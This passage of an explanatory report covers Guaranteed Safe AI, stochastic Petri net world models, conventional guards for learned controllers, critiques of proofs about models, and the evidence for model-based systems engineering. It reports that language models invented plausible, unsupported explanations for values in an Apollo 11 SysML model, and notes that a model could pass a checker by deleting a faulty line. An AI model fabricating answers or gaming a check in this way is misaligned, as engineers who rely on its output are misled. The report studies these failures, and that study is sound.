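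| Sociotechnical integration | Ways to agree on acceptable risks, and to let organisations rely on one another's proofs |

The applications area starts with security-critical software. Ammann still hopes to extend it to physical systems as the tools mature, but no longer expects early international agreement on gatekeepers. The stated aim is now to make society more resilient.

### A gas tank as a Petri net

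Ammann does not want the programme to commit to one modelling language, but it has invested in stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets (SDCPNs). Unlike a SysML v2 action definition, which only classifies completed histories, a Petri net has a rule for running it.

A Petri net has places (drawn as circles) and transitions (rectangles), connected by arrows. Places hold tokens, and the number of tokens in each place makes up the current state. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and adds new ones to the places the transition's outgoing arrows point to.

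Ink & Switch's notebook builds up the language from a customer's tank of liquid nitrogen. The tank has room for 54 units and starts with 42. When the level drops to 15, the supplier orders a load of 12, and up to two loads may be on order at once. A simplified version of the net has five transitions:

| Transition | Tokens removed | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Customer draws gas | 1 liquid | 1 space |
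| Gas evaporates | 1 liquid | 1 space |
| Supplier orders | 39 space, 1 permit | 39 space, 1 order |
| Tanker leaves | 1 order, 1 idle tanker | 1 tanker on the road |
| Tanker delivers | 12 space, 1 tanker on the road | 12 liquid, 1 idle tanker, 1 permit |

The third row tests for a low level. Liquid and space always add up to 54, so the tank has at least 39 units of space only when it holds at most 15 units of liquid. The transition puts the 39 tokens back, so testing the level does not change it.

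A program can follow every possible firing from the starting state and record each state it reaches. If a state never appears, no order of events can produce it. In this net, the tank can never fill up. The supplier orders only when the level is at 15 units or less, so even two deliveries with no consumption between them would raise it to just 39. The tank's relief valve opens when the tank is full, so the search proves that the valve never opens.

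The search can also expose a bad policy. Suppose the supplier sends another load after every 8 units the customer draws, ignoring evaporation. If the customer draws 7 of the initial 42 units and the other 35 evaporate, the tank is empty, the counter stands at 7 and no tanker is on its way. The customer cannot draw an eighth unit, so the supplier never sends another load. No transition can fire, so the net is deadlocked.

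### Time, data, differential equations and noise

The plain net shows that the deadlock can happen but not how often. It has no clock, so the customer might draw 42 units in a row while a tanker waits at the depot.

Engineers can add time to a net by giving each transition a random delay, and the transition with the shortest delay fires first. The delays are commonly exponentially distributed, so a transition with rate λ has an average delay of 1/λ. In the notebook's second net, the customer draws gas at a rate of 0.80 units per hour, evaporation removes 0.16 units per hour, and a tanker on the road arrives at a rate of 1/6 per hour, or after six hours on average. If the sampled delays are 0.45 hours for drawing, 3.1 for evaporation and 2.8 for the tanker, the customer draws a unit, the clock advances by 0.45 hours and the program samples again.

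Rates let engineers judge how dangerous the 8-unit policy is. At the rates above, about 1.6 units evaporate for every 8 drawn. Each delivery of 12 more than replaces both, so a deadlock is unlikely. But if a customer with the same evaporation drew less than 0.32 units per hour, more than 4 units would evaporate between orders, and the tank would gradually run down.

The second net adds another customer who shares the tanker. If the first customer's tank drops to its reorder point (16 units in this net) just as the tanker sets out for the other site, the first customer may wait about 19 hours: nine for that journey, four for the return and six for its own delivery. The first customer uses 0.96 units per hour, so 16 units last less than 17 hours and the tank could run out before the delivery arrives. Engineers can use the net to estimate how often sharing a tanker stops a production line.

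Tokens in a Petri net can carry data, called colour, which here distinguishes nitrogen tankers from oxygen tankers. A condition on this data, called a guard, stops the supplier from sending the wrong gas. The third net has two nitrogen tankers and one oxygen tanker, so an oxygen order may have to wait while a nitrogen tanker stands idle. Engineers can use this net to check whether changing the mix of tankers would help more than buying another one.

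Exponential delays are a poor description of driving. A journey that takes six hours on average would finish within half an hour about 8% of the time and last more than a day about 2% of the time. Differential equations help here, because they let a token's data change while it sits in a place:

d*x* = *f*(*x*, *p*) d*t*

*x* is the token's data, *p* contains fixed constants and *f* gives the rate of change. In the fourth net, each tanker's token starts with a realistic journey time, which counts down to zero. The tank's level falls smoothly, and evaporated gas raises the pressure. The pressure rises faster in a fuller tank because there is less space above the liquid. At a pressure of 8 units, the relief valve opens and 0.4 units of liquid escape as gas. The supplier can now weigh the risk of the tank running out against the gas lost by keeping it full.

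The last extension adds random noise:

d*x* = *f*(*x*, *p*) d*t* + σ(*x*, *p*) d*B*

*B* is a random process such as Brownian motion, and σ sets the size of its effect. Suppose the tank holds 15 units and a tanker will arrive in exactly 12 hours. At a steady 0.96 units per hour, about 3.5 units are left when it arrives. With σ = 1, a value invented for this example, the tank has about a 19% chance of running dry before the tanker arrives. The notebook's gas customers draw at a constant rate even in the fourth net, so its clearest examples of noise are the changing road conditions in a truck fleet model and the contamination of machines in a chip factory model.

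### From mid-air collisions to AI

Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed SDCPNs in the early 2000s at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. They wanted to support a safety case with a defensible figure for the probability of a mid-air collision. Collisions are too rare for this probability to be measured by watching traffic, and it depends on many aircraft controlled by people and automated systems. Everdij and Blom added Brownian motion to an existing kind of Petri net whose data changed over time.

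If a collision has a probability of one in a billion, engineers would need billions of ordinary simulated flights to see a few. Interacting particle methods estimate the probability in stages, using far fewer flights. A program might simulate flights until some come within 20 kilometres of each other, copy those, and continue until some of the copies come within 10 kilometres. If one in ten gets through each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

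The result is an estimate, not a proof. Exhaustive search could prove that the valve would stay shut in the plain gas net because that net has finitely many states. The more realistic tank model has infinitely many, since its level can be any real number, so exhaustive search can't check them all. Ink & Switch's notebook describes proofs for nets with continuous data and noise as an open research problem.

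Jade Master leads an ARIA-funded team working on this problem. In Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, she reports that Petrinaut, the programme's SDCPN software, now uses the team's first checking method, which is based on random sampling. The team still has to develop a temporal logic, a notation for requirements such as "the tank is never empty for more than two hours". She expects that some work on checking will still need to be done when the programme ends.

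### Is there a neural network in any of these models?

Everdij and Blom modelled people and automated procedures in air traffic, while the programme is concerned with neural networks. The notebook presents this difference in controller as the only one between the two problems, but none of its three worked examples contains a neural network. The gas supplier follows a reorder rule, the truck operator services vehicles at a wear threshold, and the chip factory prioritises work that is close to its due date. There seems to be no published SDCPN with a neural network as its controller.

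Ammann regards this as a practical problem, because a neural network is a continuous function, which the planned languages can already express. In the gas model, a network could take the tank levels and tanker positions as inputs and decide when to order. This would be easy to simulate, but proving anything about it would combine two unsolved problems, since verifiers struggle with large networks and SDCPN tools cannot yet produce proofs for continuous states.

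Two papers come close to modelling a neural controller in an SDCPN. *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models* (2026) turns a neural network into a plain Petri net, with transitions for steps such as activating a unit. The method works for binary networks, whose values have only two settings, and the Petri net doesn't model the network's surroundings. In *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock include trained controllers in models of a robot's software and verify properties that depend on both. Their work shows that a formal model can contain a neural controller, but they use RoboChart, a modelling language for robotics, so it doesn't show that an SDCPN can usefully do the same.

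### Guards that do not learn

Verifying the learned controller may be unnecessary if simpler software can overrule it. *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative" and recommends placing as little trust as possible in learned components. The most critical systems must fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish such a low rate, so engineers also need to understand how the system works, but nobody understands a large neural network well enough. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want conventional software to check the network's actions and intervene when necessary.

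Such a guard also needs a world model, which can be divided into two parts. The local model records what is around the system now, such as the distance to the object ahead. The domain model describes how those things behave, including the physics of braking.

For a drone that must stay inside a permitted area, engineers can use a conventional navigation system to supply the position and a conventional guidance system to take over if the drone reaches the boundary. Neither system needs machine learning, so the safety argument does not depend on the AI that flies the drone the rest of the time.

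Safety is harder to guarantee for a self-driving car, because even a guard with a perfect physics model cannot protect a pedestrian whom the perception system fails to report. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" or "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same local model would also have lacked a correct prediction.

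Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers for such cases. A conventional emergency system provides the assurance, for example by braking for any large object on the radar. Because it brakes hard, and sometimes unnecessarily, as for a bollard, a second AI system with its own perception tries to steer the car away from danger earlier. The safety argument relies little on this second system, which only has to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. They do not multiply the failure rates of the layers, since some scenes are hard for every system, as rain was for both the detector and the radar.

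Engineers can also change the surroundings to suit the guard. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

The domain model can be wrong even in a conventional guard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the emergency system's model has the car slowing by 7 metres per second every second after a brake delay of 0.2 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the car would travel 2 metres during the delay and 7.1 metres while braking, so the guard brakes when the pedestrian is 9.1 metres away. On a wet road where the car slows by only 4 metres per second every second, it would need 14.5 metres to stop. It would hit the pedestrian at about 6.5 metres per second, even though the guard's software had no bugs and measured the distance exactly.

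### Does a proof about the model tell us about the world?

This kind of error is critics' main objection to guaranteed safety. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly which threats matter.

The programme's own teaching example illustrates his point. A search of the first gas net proved that the relief valve never opens. The proof was correct, but the net did not include pressure. Real tanks have to vent as the liquid warms, so the notebook's later version includes it. The first proof could not have revealed the omission, because the search covered only the states that the net could represent.

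Known simplifications can also mislead. The notebook's chip factory model does not let engineers split a batch of wafers to rescue the good ones, so it underestimates output. According to the notebook, comparisons between scenarios remain valid because they all share this simplification. That is doubtful when the model is used as intended, to decide when to take machines out of service for cleaning. If a real factory can rescue part of a contaminated batch, contamination wastes fewer wafers than the model predicts, and early cleaning is less worthwhile than it appears.

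In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that adequate models are available for the most serious threats. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a program could use to derive what will happen. Even with such rules, accurate enough data about the world would be very hard to obtain. Dickson concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats.

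*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proponent's post, treats these as the two most substantial critiques and defends the approach against them. Part of the answer is that the definition covers safety only relative to the world model. Dalrymple accepted from the start that teams of people would have to audit the models. Ammann sees this concentration of trust as an advantage, because people can read and dispute a specification and its assumptions but not a file of weights. Hatfield-Dodds's alternative also relies on beliefs about the world, and if nobody writes them down, a reviewer has less to check. However, a proof may make people overconfident in its assumptions. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same system.

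Proponents also answer that a world model need not be exact. Dalrymple and Ammann want models to express Knightian uncertainty, where engineers know a range but cannot assign probabilities within it. The emergency system could assume that the car slows by anything from 3 to 7 metres per second every second, and brake early enough for the worst case. Starting to brake at 18.7 metres instead of 9.1 would cover the wet road but cause more unnecessary braking. Ice would still be outside the range, so Ammann also proposes checking during operation whether observations fit the model. A car that measured its own deceleration could detect the ice, though perhaps only once it had started to brake.

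Dickson's objection is weaker for systems like the vaccine shipment planner. The planner needs only a temperature limit that the manufacturer has established by testing, not a theory of how vaccines spoil. But an AI system that designs new molecules would need a model of what they do in the human body, and no measured limit could replace such a model.

The best practical evidence comes from software. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This shows that proofs about a model can hold in practice. But a kernel's surroundings are mostly a processor and other programs, which engineers designed and can describe far more completely than a street. ARIA planned trials in physical settings, which would have tested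 this harder case, but cancelled them. It attributes the cancellation to the urgency of cybersecurity and the pace of AI progress, not to any difficulty with modelling, so the decision does not support the critics.

General-purpose assistants are the hardest case for both approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can list the hazards of a system with a specific purpose, but a language model's hazards depend on everything people might ask of it and everywhere they might use it. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds that correctness is hard even to specify for such systems, and that a guard would probably need to use AI itself. It recommends restricting the system's purpose where possible. A medical assistant, for instance, has no reason to forward questions about making weapons to its language model.

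A restriction of this kind protects people only from systems that are subject to it. ARIA's original plan relied on the possibility that developers would not openly release the most dangerous models, and people would access them through gatekeepers. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. A perfect world model of a vaccine supply chain would keep the planner within its limits, but it would not constrain someone who used a similar AI model for another purpose.

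## Do formal models serve engineers better than prose and drawings?

Few teams need a proof about the surrounding world, but most have to choose whether to describe a design, such as the braking system, in a formal model, prose or drawings. The best form depends on how people will later want to use the description.

### Six tasks

Suppose the braking system's specification gives the top speed as 70 km/h in one chapter and 80 km/h in another, sixty pages later. A reader has to remember the first figure to notice the contradiction, and a drawing probably contains neither. If engineers assert both values for one attribute of a SysML v2 model, a solver can find the conflict. Engineers often avoid the conflict altogether by entering the speed once in the model and referring to it everywhere else. Models are therefore better than prose or drawings for finding contradictions, as long as somebody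 has entered both facts and connected them.

Models are also better for finding omissions that somebody has anticipated, such as an unguarded detector, because a program can check every element against a rule. Nobody can write a rule for an unanticipated omission, but a drawing may help reveal it, since an experienced engineer who sees the whole system in five boxes may ask where the driver's off switch is.

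Models are most clearly better than prose and drawings at tracing the effects of a change. If the carmaker switches to a new camera, a query can follow links from the camera to the detector, its requirements and its test report. A text search for "camera" would miss a sentence about "the images", and a drawing shows only what the camera is connected to. *Combining Model-Based Systems Engineering and Knowledge-Centric Systems Engineering to Design Reliable Systems* (Morote, de la Vara and colleagues, 2026) uses a commercial tool to suggest links that engineers may have forgotten to record. The researchers applied their method to eight systems, which shows that it is workable but not that it is better than careful reading. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool.

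Prose is better for conveying a reason. In SysML v2, the word `then` is enough to record that SMIRK's radar works before its detector, but explaining this choice takes sentences about the alternatives and their drawbacks. Similarly, a link from the monitor to its requirement shows what the monitor is for, but not why the engineers added a monitor instead of improving the detector. They can explain that in a comment in the model, but the comment is still prose. Prose also helps only if somebody writes it, and *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (Gower, Henshaw and Ji, 2026) cites research at Airbus which found that the reasons for decisions were scattered across meetings, emails and people's memories.

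Prose can express doubt more fully than a formal model, but it is harder to search. An engineer can write "we expect to miss at most 7% of pedestrians, but nobody has tested the detector in low sun". An ordinary SysML v2 model would record the figure as 0.07, whether it was a target, a measurement or a guess. No text search reliably lists every assumption in a long document, but a model could provide that list if engineers labelled each value. MARTE, a UML profile for real-time systems, has labels for required, estimated, calculated and measured values, but engineers don't have to use them.

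For a non-specialist, such as a member of the carmaker's board, prose is the safest form because it uses no special notation. A drawing is quicker to take in, but readers may misunderstand its arrows without realising it. SysML v2 text is the worst of the three, as few board members would know that `[0..1]` allows a detector to have no monitor. Engineers can partly solve this by generating a simple diagram from the model.

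### How many of the claimed benefits has anyone measured?

Advocates of model-based systems engineering also claim that it saves time and money and improves quality. A literature review by Kaitlin Henderson and Alejandro Salado, *Value and benefits of model-based systems engineering (MBSE)* (2021), found that two thirds of the claimed benefits were only "perceived", meaning that somebody had claimed them without evidence, and that only two papers reported measurements.

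Slides from the Systems Engineering Research Center (2020) give counts from Henderson's doctoral research on the same question. Of 847 papers that mentioned model-based systems engineering, 360 mentioned a benefit:

| Source of the claimed benefit | Papers | Share of the 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2 | 0.6% |
| Observed, without formal measurement | 27 | 7.5% |
| Perceived | 236 | 65.6% |
| Taken from another publication | 114 | 31.7% |
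| Miscellaneous | 2 | 0.6% |

The counts add up to more than 360, so some papers must fall into several categories.

Henderson and Salado call the evidence inconclusive, which doesn't mean that models don't help. Henderson, McDermott and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developing Metrics to Evaluate Digital Engineering*, still thought that researchers had done little to show the value of the approach empirically. Wheaton and Herber (2024), in *Digital Requirements Engineering with an INCOSE-Derived SysML Meta-Model*, disagree, describing its effectiveness compared with document-based work as "now well-studied" and citing four publications from 2016 to 2021. But even if all four measured a benefit and the review missed them all, the number of publications measuring a benefit would rise only from two to six.

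Success stories from individual projects are hard to interpret. According to *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025), NASA reported that system models had cut the preliminary design review cycle for the Orion spacecraft's electrical architecture from six weeks to three. Without a similar project that used documents, nobody can tell how much of the reduction came from the models and how much from other factors, such as a more experienced team.

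### Experiments with students

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a notation from the effect of the team. In *An experimental evaluation of the understanding of safety compliance needs with models* (2017), de la Vara, Marín and colleagues tested how well 16 students understood what a safety standard requires. With models, the students were on average 17% more effective and 15% more efficient, but neither difference was statistically significant. The students saw benefits in the models but were undecided about whether the models were easy to understand. The team's pilot experiment, *Do Models Improve the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs?* (2016), found evidence both for and against models. An experiment with 16 people can reliably detect only large effects, so these results are compatible with a useful benefit or with none.

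In *Traceability and sysml design slices to support safety inspections*, Briand, Falessi and colleagues planted faults in the structure and behaviour of a SysML design and asked two groups of master's students to check whether the design met its safety requirements. One group received only the design. The other also received "slices", the parts of the design relevant to a particular requirement, which a tool extracts by following traceability links. Students with slices made more correct decisions, were uncertain less often and needed less effort.

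This is good evidence for slices, but both groups worked from a SysML model, so the experiment didn't compare models with prose. The experiment supports models indirectly, because a tool needed recorded links to extract a slice. In a case study by the same researchers, slicing removed about 70% of the operations and half of the activity steps an inspector would otherwise have to read. The modelling took about 40 person-hours.

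Other experiments also compare one formal notation with another. *An Experimental Scrutiny of Visual Design Modelling* reports an experiment with 43 participants that compared VCL, a visual design language, with UML and its constraint language OCL. The OntoUML experiment, which had 100 participants, also compared OntoUML with another modelling language.

Neither de la Vara and colleagues nor Briand and colleagues tested a design with a learned component. Both also gave students short tasks, but the main promised savings come years later, when engineers have to change someone else's design. Measuring those savings would mean following comparable projects for years.

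### Apollo 11's missing thrust

A 2026 study by Gower and colleagues shows how much a good model can leave out. They chose *Apollo 11 SysML v2*, a model of the Apollo 11 mission, because they consider it exemplary by current standards. Helle and Schramm built the model because few large SysML v2 models were public, and they describe it in *Fly me to the Moon*. The model's documentation acknowledges gaps and invites contributions.

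In the model, the first stage of the Saturn V rocket must have five F-1 engines and produce at least 34.5 meganewtons (MN) of thrust at liftoff. The thrust of each engine at sea level is listed as 6.77 MN, so the five produce 33.85 MN, which is 0.65 MN too little. The model contains no check that adds up the thrust or flags the shortfall.

Apollo 11 did lift off, so the cause is probably a mistake in the reconstruction or a difference in what the two figures measure. An engineer could have exposed it with one line, here in kilonewtons:

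```
assert constraint { 5 * 6770.0 >= 34500.0 }
```

SysML v2 can express this check but doesn't require it, just as it doesn't require a detector to have a monitor.

The model also doesn't include the reason the rocket has five engines. A comment refers to the "necessary thrust" to lift the vehicle, but that would justify six engines equally well, and by the model's own figures five are too few and six would be needed. The historical reasons are in the papers of a committee that compared four engines with five in March 1961, and the thrust figure comes from a report on the flight, but neither source is part of the model.

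Gower and colleagues sort such gaps into four kinds:

| Missing information | Question about the engines | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | How did engineers arrive at five? | A comment that a program cannot follow |
| Status | Is 34.5 MN a target, an assumption or a verified value? | Nothing |
| Provenance | Who produced the figure of 6,770 kilonewtons, and how? | Nothing |
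| Reachable evidence | Can a program open the supporting documents? | No link to them |

They tested how language models respond to these gaps by asking three commercial ones fifteen questions about how values in the Apollo model had been derived. They also used a fictional system as a control, to distinguish answers based on training data from fabricated ones.

When the researchers imposed a deadline, nine of fifteen answers contained claims that the Apollo model did not support. (Three language models answering fifteen questions would give 45 answers, so this figure seems to cover only some of them.) The strongest language model produced the most fluent inventions, and every invented claim was historically plausible, so a reviewer could easily mistake such an answer for a well-informed one. Some of the invented claims may be true, but an engineer who relies on one has no record to check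 it against.

Gower and colleagues then wrote a separate file with the missing information about derivation, status, provenance and evidence. With this metadata and an instruction on how to use it, the language models gave one unsupported answer in 45 trials. Under deadline pressure, the metadata halved unsupported answers. The improvement came from models correctly declining to answer, so the metadata mostly helped them detect when the record had no answer.

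The study covers one system, and the researchers wrote the metadata by hand for the same questions they were investigating. They say the study illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Apollo 11 is also unusually well documented, so a language model can easily fill gaps from its training data. With a company's unpublished braking system, the models would have fewer facts to recall, and they might decline to answer more often or invent less plausible answers.

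The study did not compare the model with prose. A language model given the committee's papers might have explained the five engines correctly without any SysML. Gower and colleagues plan to compare unstructured documents, a model without metadata and a model with metadata, all containing the same information. They say they will consider their claim refuted if the model with metadata does no better than the one without it in two rounds of tests.

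### What a model costs

Engineers have to learn a modelling language before they can use it. Jin and colleagues describe languages such as SysML and AADL as complex and verbose, with few public examples to learn from. Reviewers also need some training, or someone has to prepare views of the model for them. According to the Systems Engineering Research Center's slides, an organisation also needs new roles, leadership support and a process for managing the change.

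Modelling tools also add work. A large project may have thousands of requirements, and Wheaton and Herber report that engineers consider SysML tools inferior to dedicated requirements software for managing them. SysML tools lack audit logs, defined workflows and good support for managing changes. Many teams therefore keep requirements in one tool and the design in another, and copy data between the two. The tools may organise the data differently, so some information gets lost. SysML v2 has a standard interface for exchanging data with other tools, but in 2024 Wheaton and Herber expected widespread adoption to take years.

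The people who maintain a model often aren't the ones who benefit from it. For example, a detector engineer may have to spend time now linking each new test report to the requirement it supports, while the benefit goes to a safety assessor next year. When a deadline approaches, the engineer has good reason to put off updating the links. Gower and colleagues cite research from 1994 that attributed the failure of many traceability efforts to this imbalance between who does the work and who benefits.

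A formal model stops matching the system if nobody updates it when the system changes. For example, the braking model defines a collision as imminent at two seconds. If a programmer changes this limit to 1.5 seconds in the car's software but not in the model, a solver will keep proving results about the old software. Prose documents also go out of date, but readers may trust an outdated model more because it has passed a formal check.

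Gower and colleagues suggest storing a fingerprint of each model element with its metadata, so that a program can detect when the element has changed. This would catch a note about the two-second limit that became outdated when somebody edited the model. To catch the change in the car's software, engineers would still have to compare the model with the code or with measurements from the car.

### Can language models write the formal model?

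If a language model could turn a prose specification into SysML v2, engineers would get a checkable model for much less work. Jin and colleagues tested 17 language models on this task with SysMBench, a collection of 151 short descriptions, each with a reference model. They used GPT-4.1 to break every generated model into single claims, such as "the camera has a port". Precision is the share of generated claims that the reference model supports, and recall is the share of the reference model's claims that the generated model covers.

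Qwen3-32B had the best F1 score, 62%. About a third of what it generated had no support in the reference (66% precision), and it missed about two fifths of what the reference contained (58% recall). One typical mistake was confusing a kind of thing with a particular thing. When asked to model a traffic signal, Claude 3 created two green signals with the same name where the reference has a specialised type.

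Jin and colleagues found that adding SysML's formal grammar or a worked example to the prompt made the wording of the generated models more similar to the references but did not make the models more accurate. Including the grammar reduced Claude 3's precision from 70% to 57%. Claude 3 tended to add optional constructs because the grammar allowed them. Including one worked example reduced recall from 56% to 47%.

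These scores no longer reflect what language models can do. The benchmark is also probably easier than real work. Its creators started from finished models, mostly from public SysML teaching material, and had annotators write descriptions that mentioned every element and nothing else, whereas real specifications have gaps and contradictions. The reference models average only 41 lines, and newer language models may have seen them in training. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* raises the same concern about TLA+, another formal language. Asking a language model to specify a famous algorithm mostly tests its memory, so SIGOPS recommends asking for a specification of how a particular piece of software actually works.

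In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) gave the same descriptions to newer language models, but tested instead whether SysIDE, a checker for industrial use, would accept the generated models. SysIDE checks for faults such as references to undefined parts and values of the wrong type. If it found errors, a program sent them back to the language model and requested a corrected version, repeating this until none were left.

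| Attempt | Share of the 604 generated models accepted so far |
|---|---|
| First version | 51.2% |
| After one repair | 84.4% |
| After two repairs | 94.4% |
| After four repairs | 99.7% |
| After seven repairs | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on the first attempt in 83% of cases, while the other three language models passed in about 40%. A grammar check alone would have been too lenient, because SysIDE rejected 60 of the 369 first versions that followed SysML v2's grammar.

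The rise from 51% to 100% shows that language models can now produce well-formed SysML v2 with the help of a checker, but LaVoie and colleagues say they did not test whether the resulting models are right. A language model could satisfy the checker by deleting a faulty line, even if the line described a real part of the system. Most of the accepted models also consist of parts, ports and connections, with very few of the requirements or numerical constraints that engineers would need to detect a fault like Apollo's missing thrust.

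Translation can also hide a gap that was visible in the prose. A careful reader of the braking system's specification would ask for the missing number behind "imminent". A language model might write `distance < 2.0 * closingSpeed`, which any checker would accept, and later engineers would have no reason to suspect that nobody had chosen the two seconds. To prevent this, Gower and colleagues propose that every number have a recorded derivation or a label marking it as unresolved, and that anything written by an AI stay in quarantine until a separate reviewer approves it. They have not built or tested such a system, and engineers in a hurry could label every number unresolved.

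### Mixing the forms

Language models could also weaken the case for formal models, since they can search prose and compare distant passages. But they seem to work better when information has some structure. In a study that Gower and colleagues cite, adding typed dependencies between elements raised a language model's precision in generating test cases for machines from 0.41 to 0.76. Nomograph's *SysML v2 as a Composable Knowledge Graph*, a software project's own report that was not peer reviewed, tested four language models on 132 tasks with SysML v2 and found that how information was presented made more difference than how it was retrieved.

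In *LLM-Assisted Semantic Alignment and Integration in Collaborative Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Li, Husung and Wang (2025) used GPT-4o to match elements in two companies' SysML v2 models. This is useful when, for example, a carmaker says "pedestrian detector" and its supplier says "person classifier". GPT-4o writes its matches in a separate package and leaves both original models unchanged. Simple prompts gave inconsistent results. The results were more stable when Li and colleagues divided the work into stages and had a person confirm each one, but they tested this on only a small set of models.

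Engineers can also make the prose itself more regular with a template, as Shahbeigi and colleagues do for failure rates. In Wheaton and Herber's version, the fields refer to elements of the model:

> [When a collision is imminent], the [car] shall [apply] [the brakes] [within 0.5 seconds].

A board member can read this, and a program can detect a missing time limit. Wheaton and Herber applied the method to two projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and initial results suggested it could quickly improve how engineers word requirements.

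*Preparing for Super-Reactivity* (Harel and Marron, 2024) proposes keeping more of the prose as it is, stored inside the formal model, and having a language model interpret it only when a simulation or analysis needs it. The word "stop", for instance, can mean standing still, slowing down or starting to press the brake, and the right meaning depends on the question being analysed. Translating the word at the start would fix one meaning for every later use.

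In Harel and Marron's trials, ChatGPT added pedestrians to a traffic scenario whose requirements did not mention any. This helps a designer looking for forgotten hazards, but for someone who wants to know what the requirements contain, it is the same kind of error as an invented reason for Apollo's five engines. ChatGPT also made mistakes when simulating a queue of cars behind one that had stalled. Harel and Marron ask whether engineers could trust such answers for a large system, and whether a tool able to check them all would make the language model unnecessary. They suggest random tests of the answers and small extracts from the model that people can check.

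## How are AI systems documented and assured in practice?

Engineers in the car and aviation industries have used modelling languages and assurance cases for systems with learned components, although most published examples come from research projects. Developers of general-purpose AI mostly describe their systems in prose, with tables of test results. EU law requires many AI companies to document their systems but lets them choose the notation.

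### Vehicles, aviation and industry

Some regulated industries have long used safety cases, in which companies must argue that they meet the regulator's goals. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil, railways and high-rise housing followed, each after fatal accidents. Habli and colleagues support this goal-based approach but acknowledge that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork, a risk highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan. They also cite critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

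Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI in critical systems, put assurance arguments inside Capella, an open-source modelling tool for designing systems. Capella had no built-in support for assurance cases, so the research institute IRT SystemX commissioned an extension from the software company Obeo. The approach, described in *Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification* (Mussot, Jenn and colleagues, 2024), begins with a model of the workflow engineers use to build an AI system.

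For the pedestrian detector, this workflow might include the activities "collect images" and "train network", with a set of labelled images passing from one to the other. Capella calls something that passes between activities an exchange item. An engineer could attach the property "the images cover heavy rain" to the image set, then build a GSN argument that the property holds. The system model would record which item the claim is about, whereas a GSN diagram on its own identifies the item only through the wording of the goal.

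Obeo's *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using Assurance Cases* explains that engineers write properties in prose, as formatted text, and that a glossary and automatic suggestions help them link one defined term to another. A program can follow those links, but it cannot use them to check whether the images cover heavy rain. The extension also exports the properties and arguments as a Word document, so people can read them without opening Capella.

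The programme's engineers also used assurance cases to plan tests. Jenn's slides, *Assurance cases* (2022), link the items in the workflow to the ways they can fail, and those failures to strategies for dealing with them. Each strategy is a tree of goals and solutions that determines what the engineers have to do. For heavy rain, one strategy might require more photographs and another a proof of robustness to simulated rain. The engineers can record where each strategy applies and its limitations before choosing one. Mussot and colleagues provide tools that generate a verification plan from the argument.

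In *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024) worked on representing doubt in assurance arguments, using the robustness of trained networks as their example. They planned to add the result to Capella. Obeo reports that IRT SystemX made the extension available to all its internal users, but the only assessment Obeo quotes is praise from Jenn, a project partner. Nobody seems to have published a count of the faults engineers found by using it.

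Nolte and Maurer (2025), in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, instead modelled the traffic around a self-driving car. They first compared ISO 15288, the general systems engineering standard that Rudder used, with two car standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 deals with faults, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a parked van blocking a camera's view. The car standards had their own terms for many of the same concepts.

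The comparison also found that ISO 15288 requires traceability documents for every process. ISO 26262 requires links from hardware and software safety requirements to the corresponding designs, while ISO 21448 describes traceability only as "desirable". Neither car standard addresses the needs of people outside the car in much detail. Nolte and Maurer think this made sense when carmakers mainly had to understand their customers, but a self-driving car also affects the general public.

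They then collected the concepts in an ontology and derived a SysML profile from it. The profile adds labels such as «Pedestrian» and «Ego» (the car under design) to SysML's ordinary blocks. A traffic expert can recognise these labels, and a reviewer can trace each one back to the ontology.

In one worked example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. One diagram lists the road users, lanes and markings, and another puts the events in order. A third links a failure to detect the hidden pedestrian to a late stop, a collision and physical harm. These links make the reason for a safety requirement easy to trace. However, the diagrams give the number of pedestrians as `0..*`, so they would also fit a street with no pedestrians.

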